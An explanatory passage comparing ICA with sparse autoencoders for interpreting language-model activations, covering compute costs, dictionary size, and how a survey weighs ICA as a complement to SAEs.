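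The SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100, a data centre GPU. Liu and Han's million-token fits to GPT-2 Small averaged about 230 iterations per layer, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, which a modern GPU can do in about a minute. Each iteration takes about nine times as long for Gemma 2 2B, because the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of dimensions, but a fit would still take only minutes.

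Liu and Han contrast ICA with Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Training Gemma Scope took 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE and more than a fifth of the computation needed to train GPT-3. That computation covered hundreds of SAEs with tens of millions of features in total, so studying one layer would take much less. Cunningham and colleagues trained each of their small SAEs in under an hour. Where a public SAE exists, a researcher can download it instead of training one.

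The saving matters most when researchers study a new model or refit the method on many kinds of text. A list of 2,304 components is also easier to read through than one of 73,728. But if a layer stores tens of thousands of features, only a large dictionary has room for most of them.

Liu and Han accept this limit and present ICA as a complement to SAEs. They suggest using ICA first to see which layers and concepts look interesting, then training an SAE where the extra detail justifies the effort. Their results support this use better than they support replacing SAEs, because a researcher exploring a new model can tolerate some misleading components if they are easy to test.

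Barez and colleagues note in their survey that early work found no gain in interpretability from ICA over SAEs. They take Liu and Han's results to suggest that poor implementations may have limited ICA's performance. They leave open whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or a method with "underestimated, substantial headroom". In their summary table, they are more cautious and recommend ICA for cases where features are independent. Taken literally, this condition would exclude language models, whose features are almost certainly dependent, but Liu and Han obtained useful components from such models' activations.
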